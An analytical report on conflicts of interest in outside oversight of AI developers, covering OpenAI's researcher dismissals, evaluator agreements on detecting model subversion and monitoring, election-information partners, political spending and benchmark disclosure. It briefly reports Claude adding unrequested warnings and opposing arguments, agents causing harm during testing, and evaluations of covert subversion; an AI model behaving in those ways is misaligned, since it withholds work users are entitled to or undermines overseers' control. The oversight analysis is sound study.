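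OpenAI explained the firings in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said that an internal investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in a public letter. OpenAI said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, but it didn't describe the breach. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, relays a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

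Korbak and Balesni both said that OpenAI linked their dismissal to their contact with outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's account that OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter,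 Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if Korbak's job included talking to METR, he could have told METR something the rules forbade. OpenAI could equally have used a small breach as an excuse to dismiss three critics. Its silence about the details is consistent with either account, because employers have legal and practical reasons not to discuss individual dismissals.

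Both cases may affect other staff in much the same way. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, and never learns what he said, has a good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was close to signing contracts with outside assessors. Balesni had worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November.

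### OpenAI's four agreements

Each of OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire covers a defined question, and the terms differ.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. METR will be able to sample versions of the model saved during the run, along with monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within those limits. thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI calls this work "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a wider test of the company's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

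Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public. This is a serious limit, because a model that OpenAI uses only internally can still cause harm. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents could do so during testing. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have broader access and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.

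Goodfire will use its own software to study what happens inside models as they train. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but ITPro reports that Goodfire will also publish them.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subversion (secretly working against the developer's intentions), that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The table compares this agreement with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on Apollo's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, and on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

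| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Internal information | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with stated exceptions | What the four claims require; OpenAI may withhold some for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
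| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Saying what is missing | May describe and dispute redactions | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

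Apollo's protections are better than they may look. OpenAI has agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that OpenAI lets Apollo explain the terms and limits of its work in public, which Apollo considers essential. METR, by contrast, was not free to disclose redactions in the summer pilot. But OpenAI's promise not to hide unfavourable information is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI will rarely need to give embarrassment as its reason for withholding a document if it can call the document a trade secret.

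The rule on staff conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI officially confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible, since an employee may misremember or repeat a rumour that the company shouldn't have to answer for.

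The rule could also make staff less candid. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for three weeks to save time. Apollo can't find any record of this, so it asks OpenAI to attest to it. OpenAI has authorised only a few people to talk to Apollo, and only one or two of them worked on that monitor, so a manager could soon guess who talked. The engineer will foresee this, and the October dismissals will give her more reason to worry. Private interviews would help less than METR hopes if the evaluator has to report what it hears to the company.

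### Sam Altman's September pledge

Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators access like an employee's. Within a day of OpenAI's announcement, many researchers complained that its agreements fell short of this. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company approves the members of several research teams and can choose which staff they speak to. It contrasted this with METR's October proposal that evaluators should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

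Thezvi listed similar gaps: the projects are short, the assessors can't read Slack (the messaging system used for much of a company's informal discussion), and none of the four reviews checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord and, according to thezvi, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

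The dismissed researchers also criticised the terms. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why, when Altman had already promised the auditors much more. Korbak objected that OpenAI treated auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. Both men have a grievance against the company, but anyone can check their criticism against the published terms.

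Pravda.ru, which isn't a strong source, also relays an OpenAI spokesperson's reply to the American broadcaster NPR. She said that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. All of this may be true, and it explains why OpenAI might start small. But assessors still don't have the same access as employees, who can question colleagues without needing an approved list.

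Policy advocate Nathan Calvin, also quoted by thezvi, called METR's part of the arrangement extremely narrow but considered the four projects a reasonable first step. That seems about right. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to test, and a well-supported finding on any of them would be useful. But a good result would apply only to those claims, and OpenAI could not fairly cite it as evidence that outsiders had inspected the company and found it safe.

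### Reports published so far

No evaluator appears to have published findings labelled as a product of these agreements by early December 2026. METR's *Updates* page for 23 November lists two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. Both came out after METR's team gained employee-level access, but the page doesn't connect these reviews to the new arrangement. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in much the same way before. METR's 22 October report on OpenAI's monitoring came from the summer pilot, which ran under the older terms.

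Apollo plans two reports on OpenAI, one on what training rewards and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. If Apollo's four months began around the announcement, they will end in about March 2027. Nobody will know how the redaction clauses work in practice until an evaluator finds something that Anthropic or OpenAI would much rather not make public.

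## Partners in election-integrity programmes

Election partners depend on the developer for information much less than embedded evaluators do, who get almost everything they see from it. Anyone with a chatbot account can ask where to vote and check the answer on a state's official website. But a partner also lends the developer its name, and in an election, voters of both parties have to accept that partner.

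Some partners test what a chatbot tells people about voting, or try to make it write propaganda. Others supply polling locations, registration deadlines or vote counts. In 2026 Anthropic also asked outside groups to review how Claude handles political conversations. Conflicts of interest matter most when the partner judges the developer, as testers and reviewers do. An organisation that supplies deadlines does not judge the developer, although people may trust the whole chatbot because they see the organisation's name.

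### Policy vulnerability testing

Anthropic has red-teamed Claude on elections since 2023, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024). Its most thorough method, policy vulnerability testing, involves outside specialists throughout. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes three stages:

1. Planning. Anthropic and its partners choose a subject, such as the rules for voting, equal treatment of candidates, or the ways someone might aim false claims at particular voters.
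2. Testing. The specialists write questions and put them to the model several times. They begin with what an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts, and move on to attempts at misuse. They record the answers, write down the correct ones, and compare the model's behaviour with Anthropic's policies.
3. Reviewing. The specialists and Anthropic's staff meet to discuss the findings and decide which problems to fix first.

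Specialists can ask only a limited number of questions by hand, so Anthropic shows some of their questions to a language model, which writes hundreds more in the same style. Staff checked 64 of more than 700 such questions about EU elections and found 89% of those 64 relevant. After testing, Anthropic changes the model being tested or its instructions and repeats the tests.

In one round of testing, the specialists found that an earlier Claude model sometimes gave wrong or outdated answers about registering to vote, because it had no access to the internet. Anthropic drew up about ten remedies, including rewarding the model during training for sending people to official sources, which Anthropic says improved the rate of such referrals by 10.4%. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports more than a dozen rounds of testing and mentions elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, Britain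 and France among those the company prepared for.

The method evidently finds real mistakes. But it is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, because the specialists help Anthropic improve Claude and Anthropic publishes the results. The 2024 description names only one specialist, Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Readers can't tell which findings were hers or whether she agreed with the order in which Anthropic fixed the problems. Her involvement is good evidence that the questions were sensible, but weaker evidence that Claude now answers them well.

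### Anthropic's partners

Anthropic has pointed American users to Democracy Works' TurboVote since early 2024. On 14 October 2026 it announced, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026), that Claude would start answering questions such as where to vote directly from Democracy Works' data later that month, so that users wouldn't have to leave the conversation.

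ISD was a partner again in 2026, when it and the McCain Institute, named after the late Republican senator John McCain, tested Claude's defences against election misuse in the United States, Israel and Brazil. ISD also runs its own tests of chatbots. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) describes an ISD study of six models that used 2,400 questions and answers about voting in ten states. The models' performance on some general questions differed by 16% on average between English and Spanish. Readers of ISD's comparisons would want to know that it also helps a developer, although the partnership doesn't necessarily make it biased.

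In April 2026 Anthropic said it was working on political fairness with a separate set of partners: The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University; the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank; and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can shape AI. By October, The Future of Free Speech and the Collective Intelligence Project had found that Claude rarely refused a request but sometimes added unrequested warnings or opposing arguments, for example by putting the other side's view into an email supporting a cause. The Foundation for American Innovation had found that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions.

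That last finding was awkward for Anthropic, which published its own bias test, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). Anthropic's willingness to repeat a conservative group's criticism is some evidence that it didn't control the review. The other faults, such as adding too many caveats, are easier to admit because few people will be outraged by them.

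Anthropic says its newer 5.5 models score 99% on its own test of even-handedness. The Foundation tested an older model, so both results could be true, but Anthropic's score doesn't show that it has fixed the problem the Foundation found. The Foundation could check whether it has by repeating its test on the new models.

At least one of the three reviewers, the Collective Intelligence Project, already knew Anthropic well, because in 2023 the two had asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. For a research pilot unrelated to elections, which began in February 2026, Anthropic said it chose outside groups partly because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with problems in the pilot. Choosing partners this way is sensible for a pilot, but it favours people who have been easy to work with.

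### OpenAI's partners

OpenAI has used its election partners mainly to supply information. In 2024 it worked with the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members include most states' chief election officials, and directed users to CanIVote.org (Prem and Kshirsagar, *AI Election Policy*, 2026). In 2026 it switched to Democracy Works for voting information and the Associated Press for vote counts.

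OpenAI's equivalent of policy vulnerability testing is harder to identify. In 2024 OpenAI said that it red-teamed new systems and asked outside partners for feedback before releasing them. Its 2026 election plan describes a political bias test that the company designed itself and names no outside reviewer of the results. Because OpenAI hasn't named any election reviewers, readers can't check whether they are independent.

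Announcing a partner also doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will refer users to it. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects tested five models with the help of more than 40 state and local election officials. According to Quartz's *AI chatbots are nowhere near ready for this year's elections*, the testers asked 26 common voting questions, rated 130 answers, and judged 51% of them inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most accurate of the five. But according to The Daily Beast's *Study Finds AI Models Gave False, Harmful Answers About Elections*, it never sent the testers to CanIVote.org, although OpenAI had pledged to direct people there. The sample was small, and the test came early in the election year, but it shows how a developer can gain credibility from a partner's name before the partnership has changed the chatbot's answers.

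### Who funds the partners

AP has the clearest financial relationship with a developer. It will supply OpenAI with vote counts until the 2028 general election, according to its press release, reproduced in Awesome Capital's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026). The price doesn't appear to be public. Drecksler's *OpenAI strikes deal with the Associated Press to license its U.S. election* adds that AP had earlier licensed its news stories to OpenAI for two years, and that it also sells vote counts to CNN and Fox News.

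AP supplies the same vote counts to many customers, so it could hardly alter them to please one. Its journalism is more exposed to a conflict of interest, because AP also reports on OpenAI, including on the dismissal of the three safety researchers. News organisations have long had a similar conflict with their advertisers, and usually manage it by keeping sales staff away from the newsroom.

Democracy Works publishes much less about its terms. Its *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) explains how AI companies use the organisation's data but doesn't mention a price. Some companies answer voters directly from the data, some send them to TurboVote, and others do both. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said whether it pays for the data.

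Democracy Works' known funding comes largely from foundations. Grantable's *Democracy Works Inc*, a profile compiled from American tax filings, lists $31.3 million in grants from 57 funders between 2018 and 2025. The three largest funders, Quadrivium, the Chicago Community Trust and the New Venture Fund, gave about half of it. The Hewlett Foundation's *Democracy Works* records a two-year grant of $350,000 for general running costs. Democracy Works has also announced a gift from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. With that many donors, the organisation could probably survive without any one developer's money.

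Democracy Works gains something from the developers even if they pay nothing. It called ChatGPT the most widely used AI tool in the United States when it announced the OpenAI partnership. A charity that wants to inform voters can reach millions this way, and can tell its donors so. If its staff noticed that ChatGPT was garbling their data, they would have a reason to complain privately and keep quiet in public. This incentive matters little when Democracy Works only supplies data, but it would matter a lot if a developer asked the charity to certify that the answers were correct.

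OpenAI both receives help from election officials and gives it to them. It has offered state election authorities and makers of voting systems free special access to its models for cyber defence. Officials should have better protection against hackers. But some officials in similar roles tested chatbots in 2024 and found them inadequate, and an official whose office relies on a free OpenAI tool may be slower to do that again.

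| Partner | Work | Known tie to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy Works | Voting information for Anthropic and OpenAI | Wide reach through their chatbots; no payment terms published |
| AP | Vote counts for OpenAI | OpenAI is a paying customer |
| ISD and McCain Institute | Tests of Claude's defences against misuse | No payment terms published |
| The Future of Free Speech, Foundation for American Innovation, Collective Intelligence Project | Reviews of Claude's political conversations | No payment terms published; the last had worked with Anthropic before |
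| State election authorities | Official information, and briefings from OpenAI on cyber defence | Free access to OpenAI's models |

The lack of disclosure is most serious for the five organisations that test or review Claude. Anthropic calls them independent, and nothing suggests otherwise, but the company doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it paid them, covered their costs or gave them free credits.

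### Nonpartisan standing

A partner has nonpartisan standing if reasonable supporters of each main party accept that it treats their side fairly. Financial independence is different because it depends on the partner's ties to the developer. Democracy Works could refuse all funding from OpenAI and still have no standing with many Republicans. AP takes OpenAI's money, but this alone gives neither party a reason to think AP's vote counts favour the other.

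American law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates but lets them take positions on disputed questions such as voting by post. An organisation can therefore be legally nonpartisan and still appear to one party to favour the other.

Democracy Works has faced this objection. In *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Stoll attacked OpenAI and Anthropic for choosing the group. Stoll pointed out that it had received money from George Soros's Open Society and from Pierre Omidyar, both liberal billionaires, and that it supports wider use of postal voting. Stoll also quoted the group's chief executive defending students' right to protest on campus, and complained that TurboVote's description of a senator's job mentions impeachment trials.

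The last point is weak, since senators do hold impeachment trials. The donors and the chief executive's statements are better evidence of which way the organisation's supporters lean, but none of this shows that TurboVote serves Republicans worse. A registration deadline is the same for everybody, and anyone can check it against the state's website. Choosing what to emphasise, such as whether to mention postal voting first, leaves more room for bias, but Stoll gave no example of a voter receiving wrong information.

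Distrust can do harm even when the information is correct, since a Republican who believes that TurboVote is a Democratic project may ignore a correct deadline and miss it. Developers also have reason to fear political retaliation. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave money for election administration in 2020. Bernard describes the donation as politically neutral, yet Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with prison over it.

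One answer is to use partners from different parts of the political spectrum. Conservatives are more likely to believe the Foundation for American Innovation than a liberal group about whether Claude is fair. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it answered charges of bias by citing the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The institute had found an earlier version of Claude less biased than most rivals' models, though Anthropic chose which study to cite. A reviewer that one party trusts may have little credibility with the other, so a developer needs to use several reviewers and publish all their findings.

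Democracy Works says it gets its data from election officials, who might seem the safest source because both parties have to accept the rules they set. Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* (2024) shows that Google and TikTok also chose Democracy Works in 2024. Each developer would otherwise have to assemble the information itself, and the country has about 10,000 election jurisdictions by Democracy Works' count. Republicans who distrust the organisation haven't so far proposed another that does the same work.

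### Political spending by developers and their executives

The developers also had their own interests in the 2026 midterms. CNA's *Anthropic to add US voting information to Claude before midterms* notes that election features could help Anthropic draw more users. The developers had a bigger interest in how AI is regulated. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic calls for stricter rules and supports state laws such as New York's and California's.

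Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give directly to candidates. According to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. A further $100 million was tied to a venture capital firm that owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

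Public First is its rival. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put the group's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, so the company seems to have given about $40 million in all. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives figures for both networks after the vote.

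| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Link to a developer | $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife | About $40 million from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided at the time | 10 |

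Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Afterwards, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

Both networks backed Democrats and Republicans, but the Brockmans' other giving was more partisan. Pigman reports that they gave $25 million to Trump's political funds in 2025. After the election, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) put the couple's political spending at $50 million, mainly for Republican campaigns. That figure may just be the sum of their gifts to Trump's funds and to Leading the Future.

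Some accounts blur the difference between a company and its executives. 444's *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites a New York Times estimate from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent $55.7 million on the elections. But the $25 million linking OpenAI to Leading the Future came from Brockman, the company's president, and his wife, whereas Anthropic gave company money to Public First. On this narrow point Anthropic is more directly involved than OpenAI, though voters may not care much about the distinction.

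The companies emphasise that they are independent of these groups. This fairly answers the charge that they wrote the advertisements, but they still have an interest in who wins. Anthropic has also defended its donation, saying there were "few organized efforts" to mobilise people who understood the stakes of AI, while "vast resources" had gone to organisations on the other side. According to AI Productivity, Anthropic openly accepted that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture the regulators. Stricter rules could indeed hurt smaller rivals more than a company that can afford to comply.

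### Whether the spending compromises the election programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise neutral answers about candidates, but one of the companies and the president of the other fund efforts to elect some of those candidates. Under the definition used here, each developer has a secondary interest in what its chatbot tells voters.

The risk this creates depends on what voters ask. Neither company gains by getting a registration deadline wrong, because the error would affect supporters of every candidate. But if a voter in Bores's district had asked Claude or ChatGPT which candidate would be best on technology, there would have been no official answer to give. The chatbot would have had to select which votes and speeches to mention, whose criticism to repeat and how confident to sound. A small bias across thousands of such answers could affect a close primary without any single voter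 being able to detect it.

Nobody has shown that either company did this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Either company would need engineers to slant a model towards a list of candidates, and some of those engineers would probably object. OpenAI's staff objected to a legal donation by the company's president, so it's hard to imagine them all keeping quiet about a rigged chatbot. Getting caught would also hurt either company far more than a seat in Congress would help it.

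Unintended bias is more plausible. Anthropic's staff may believe that a supporter of strict AI laws is the more responsible candidate, and may not notice when Claude describes that candidate slightly too favourably. General tests of left-right balance wouldn't detect this, because support for AI regulation crosses party lines.

In a better test, researchers would ask Claude and ChatGPT identical questions about candidates Public First backed, candidates Leading the Future backed, and similar candidates neither group backed. If Claude's answers were consistently more favourable than ChatGPT's to Public First's candidates and less favourable to Leading the Future's, an ordinary lean to the left or right couldn't explain the difference. No such study seems to exist yet.

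So the spending is a poor reason to distrust what Claude or ChatGPT tells people about polling places, but a better one to discount the political-neutrality scores each company gives itself and to want outside reviewers whose methods and results the company doesn't control. It also puts the partners in an uncomfortable position, because people may associate Democracy Works with Brockman's gifts to Trump or Anthropic's fight with him even if the group keeps its data free of politics.

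### Meta's fact-checkers and the 2020 election studies

Social media companies faced the same problems earlier. In December 2016 Facebook, now Meta, began working with outside fact-checkers, whom it paid to review posts. The International Fact-Checking Network certified them on criteria that included nonpartisanship. The fact-checkers judged whether a post was false, and Meta decided how to respond, for example by showing it to fewer people. Meta also exempted politicians' own posts, so the programme did not cover posts by the people whose false claims mattered most in an election.

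In January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States. He called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, which its users write. The fact-checkers replied that they had never removed a post, because Meta set the penalties.

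Critics on the right had complained for years that the fact-checkers were unfair to conservatives, and much less often that they were soft on Meta. Their certification as nonpartisan didn't protect them once much of the public had stopped believing it. Meta's payments made them vulnerable, because some organisations would lose an important part of their income if Meta decided to stop paying. A developer could drop an election partner just as quickly after an attack like the Daily Wire's.

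For Meta's studies of the 2020 American election, a team of academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker worked with Meta's researchers on experiments that changed what consenting users saw. One experiment replaced Facebook's usual feed with posts in chronological order. After three months, this had changed what people saw on the site but had no clear effect on their political attitudes. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023.

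Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's independent observer. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it shouldn't be the model for future work. Meta's employees handled the raw data and knew what information the company held. The academics couldn't ask for information they didn't know existed, and Meta had no clear incentive to tell them about it.

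The researchers point to the safeguards they had agreed with Meta. The academics took no pay from the company, registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and had the final say over the papers. These safeguards are strong protection against a company burying or rewriting a result, but they do less to limit its control over the conditions of the experiment. In 2024 another group of scientists pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its usual feed around the election, during the experiment, so the ordinary feed used in the comparison contained less unreliable news than it normally would.

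Nobody could have run these experiments without Meta's permission. Chatbots are easier to study because outsiders can question them without asking the developer.

### Tests made without the developers

Several groups tested chatbots before the midterms without a developer's invitation, and their headline results vary widely. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, found errors in 32.5% of answers, though it found that the chatbots firmly rejected conspiracy theories about rigged elections. In October, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, or 10.9% if it included misleading claims.

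Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions and in how strictly people marked the answers. A developer choosing its own tester could therefore have got a far more reassuring number from IFPG than from Forum AI without anyone being dishonest.

IFPG's figures for voting questions are less reassuring. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave a Michigan voter were later than the real ones.

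Six months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its models responded appropriately to at least 99.8% of 600 election prompts. The two results are compatible because Anthropic checked whether Claude helped with legitimate requests and refused harmful ones, while IFPG checked whether the facts were right. A reader who saw only Anthropic's number could easily have concluded that Claude was a reliable guide to voting.

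Anthropic replied that IFPG had run some of its tests through an API, a connection for software, where some of Claude's key safeguards might not have been active. IFPG said it had compared this with the ordinary website and got similar results. Claude was not due to start answering from Democracy Works' data until later in October, so some of IFPG's tests may have come before the change. ChatGPT's link to the same data was working by 20 October. Repeating the test a few weeks later might have shown how much the partner helped.

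These testers also have interests. Forum AI's business is evaluating models, so alarming results could win it customers. Democratic strategists founded Dewey Square Group, the consultancy that did the research for IFPG, so some Republicans may distrust it. But the testers' incentives differ from the developers' and from each other's. Forum AI and the Brennan Center both found errors in about a third of responses. Because they have nothing obvious to gain from reaching the same answer, it is hard to attribute that result to either one's interests.

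The public seems to share some of the testers' caution. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship in which 60% of respondents had little or no trust that AI tools would be impartial about candidates.

CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes how a Princeton team recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. The users installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts, so the researchers needed no special access from OpenAI. They did use models from Anthropic and OpenAI to rate the answers for slant. They tested 160 users' accounts before the midterms and 167 about a week after, and published preliminary results.

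Before the election, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to people who wanted voting advice, and afterwards in none. It also became more likely to recommend a candidate. When users named the issue they cared about most and asked whom they should vote for, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in two of 576 answers before the election. When they asked afterwards whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616, mostly naming Democrats.

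The researchers can't say whether the end of the election or the past tense of the new questions caused the change, or whether the loss of Democracy Works contributed to it. Dropping a voting-information service in November has a harmless explanation, since voters no longer need to find a polling place. But a voter who hears a week after the election that she should have backed the other candidate may well remember it at the next one.

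## Disclosure of ties and how audiences react to it

The easiest remedy for a conflict of interest is to tell people about it and let them decide how much it matters. If they disclose their ties, a developer doesn't have to stop its payments and an evaluator doesn't have to sell shares or turn down work. Professions therefore tend to try disclosure early. The results have been mixed, partly because many disclosures are vague or late, and partly because people don't always react to them sensibly.

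### What an adequate disclosure contains

An adequate disclosure states the payer (including any company behind an intermediary), the amount or at least its scale, the access that each side gave the other, the publication terms and any other ties.

The amount of support matters because "support from OpenAI" could mean $500 of credits or half of an organisation's budget. The evaluator may have access to the developer's unreleased models. The developer may also have access to the evaluator's test questions, which is easier to overlook.

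The disclosure also has to reach the right people in time, including anyone who relies on the finding, contributes work or lends their name to the project. If a specialist learns who paid for her test questions only after she has handed them over, she can't take them back.

An evaluator can disclose its ties to a developer and the limits of its review in a few sentences. Readers might still distrust the report, but they would know why. An invented disclosure might read: "The developer paid us $400,000 for this review, about 8% of our income this year. We had the final model for three weeks but saw no training records. The developer read our draft and removed two passages for security reasons. One member of our team worked there until 2024."

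### What developers and reviewers disclose now

OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, comes close to this standard. It names the payer (OpenAI), the amount ($2 million) and the recipient (a scientific network under the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI). Researchers keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. The announcement leaves out whether the researchers will get any data from OpenAI, which could matter a great deal in a study of how children use chatbots.

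METR lists its donors but not the amounts they gave. It promises to disclose in its assessments of companies any conflict of interest that it couldn't remove. The assessment is the right place for this disclosure because its readers may not look for a separate policy page. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, also requires disclosure.

Other disclosures are partial. Anthropic has said that it pays Accenture and has described the access it gives the firm, but the fee isn't public. OpenAI has said that it offers its outside assessors payment or credits and that payment never depends on the results. That policy is reassuring, but a reader of one system card still needs to know which of the assessors named in it took money. The researchers who traced the evaluations in 75 system cards had to look up the evaluators' funders separately.

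Advisory councils get less attention. In announcing its well-being council, OpenAI named the members but doesn't appear to have said whether it pays them. The terms for most of the election partners are also missing. In these examples, developers disclose more about access than about money.

### The FrontierMath benchmark

A dispute over the mathematics test FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a disclosure is late and incomplete. The research institute Epoch AI made the test and introduced it in November 2024 as a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. The best models at the time solved no more than 2% of them.

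Epoch had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a small set. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but didn't receive it until shortly before OpenAI was ready to announce its next model, o3.

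On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on Epoch's math benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that this was the paper's fifth version. The added sentence disclosed OpenAI's support, but not that the company owned the problems and had most of the answers.

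Many of the mathematicians didn't know either. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use them. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, without naming it, and later acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell all of them the same. Some might have refused to take part if they had known, because a person who writes hard problems to help the public measure AI may not want to give one developer a private copy.

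In January 2025, a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained publicly. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians. Epoch then published a fuller account. The table shows how much the public could learn at each stage.

| | November 2024 | 20 December 2024 | After Epoch's account of January 2025 |
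|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Nothing | OpenAI thanked for "support" | OpenAI commissioned the problems |
| Amount | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI's access | Nothing | Nothing | All problems, and all solutions outside a 50-problem set |
| Publication terms | Nothing | Nothing | Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems |

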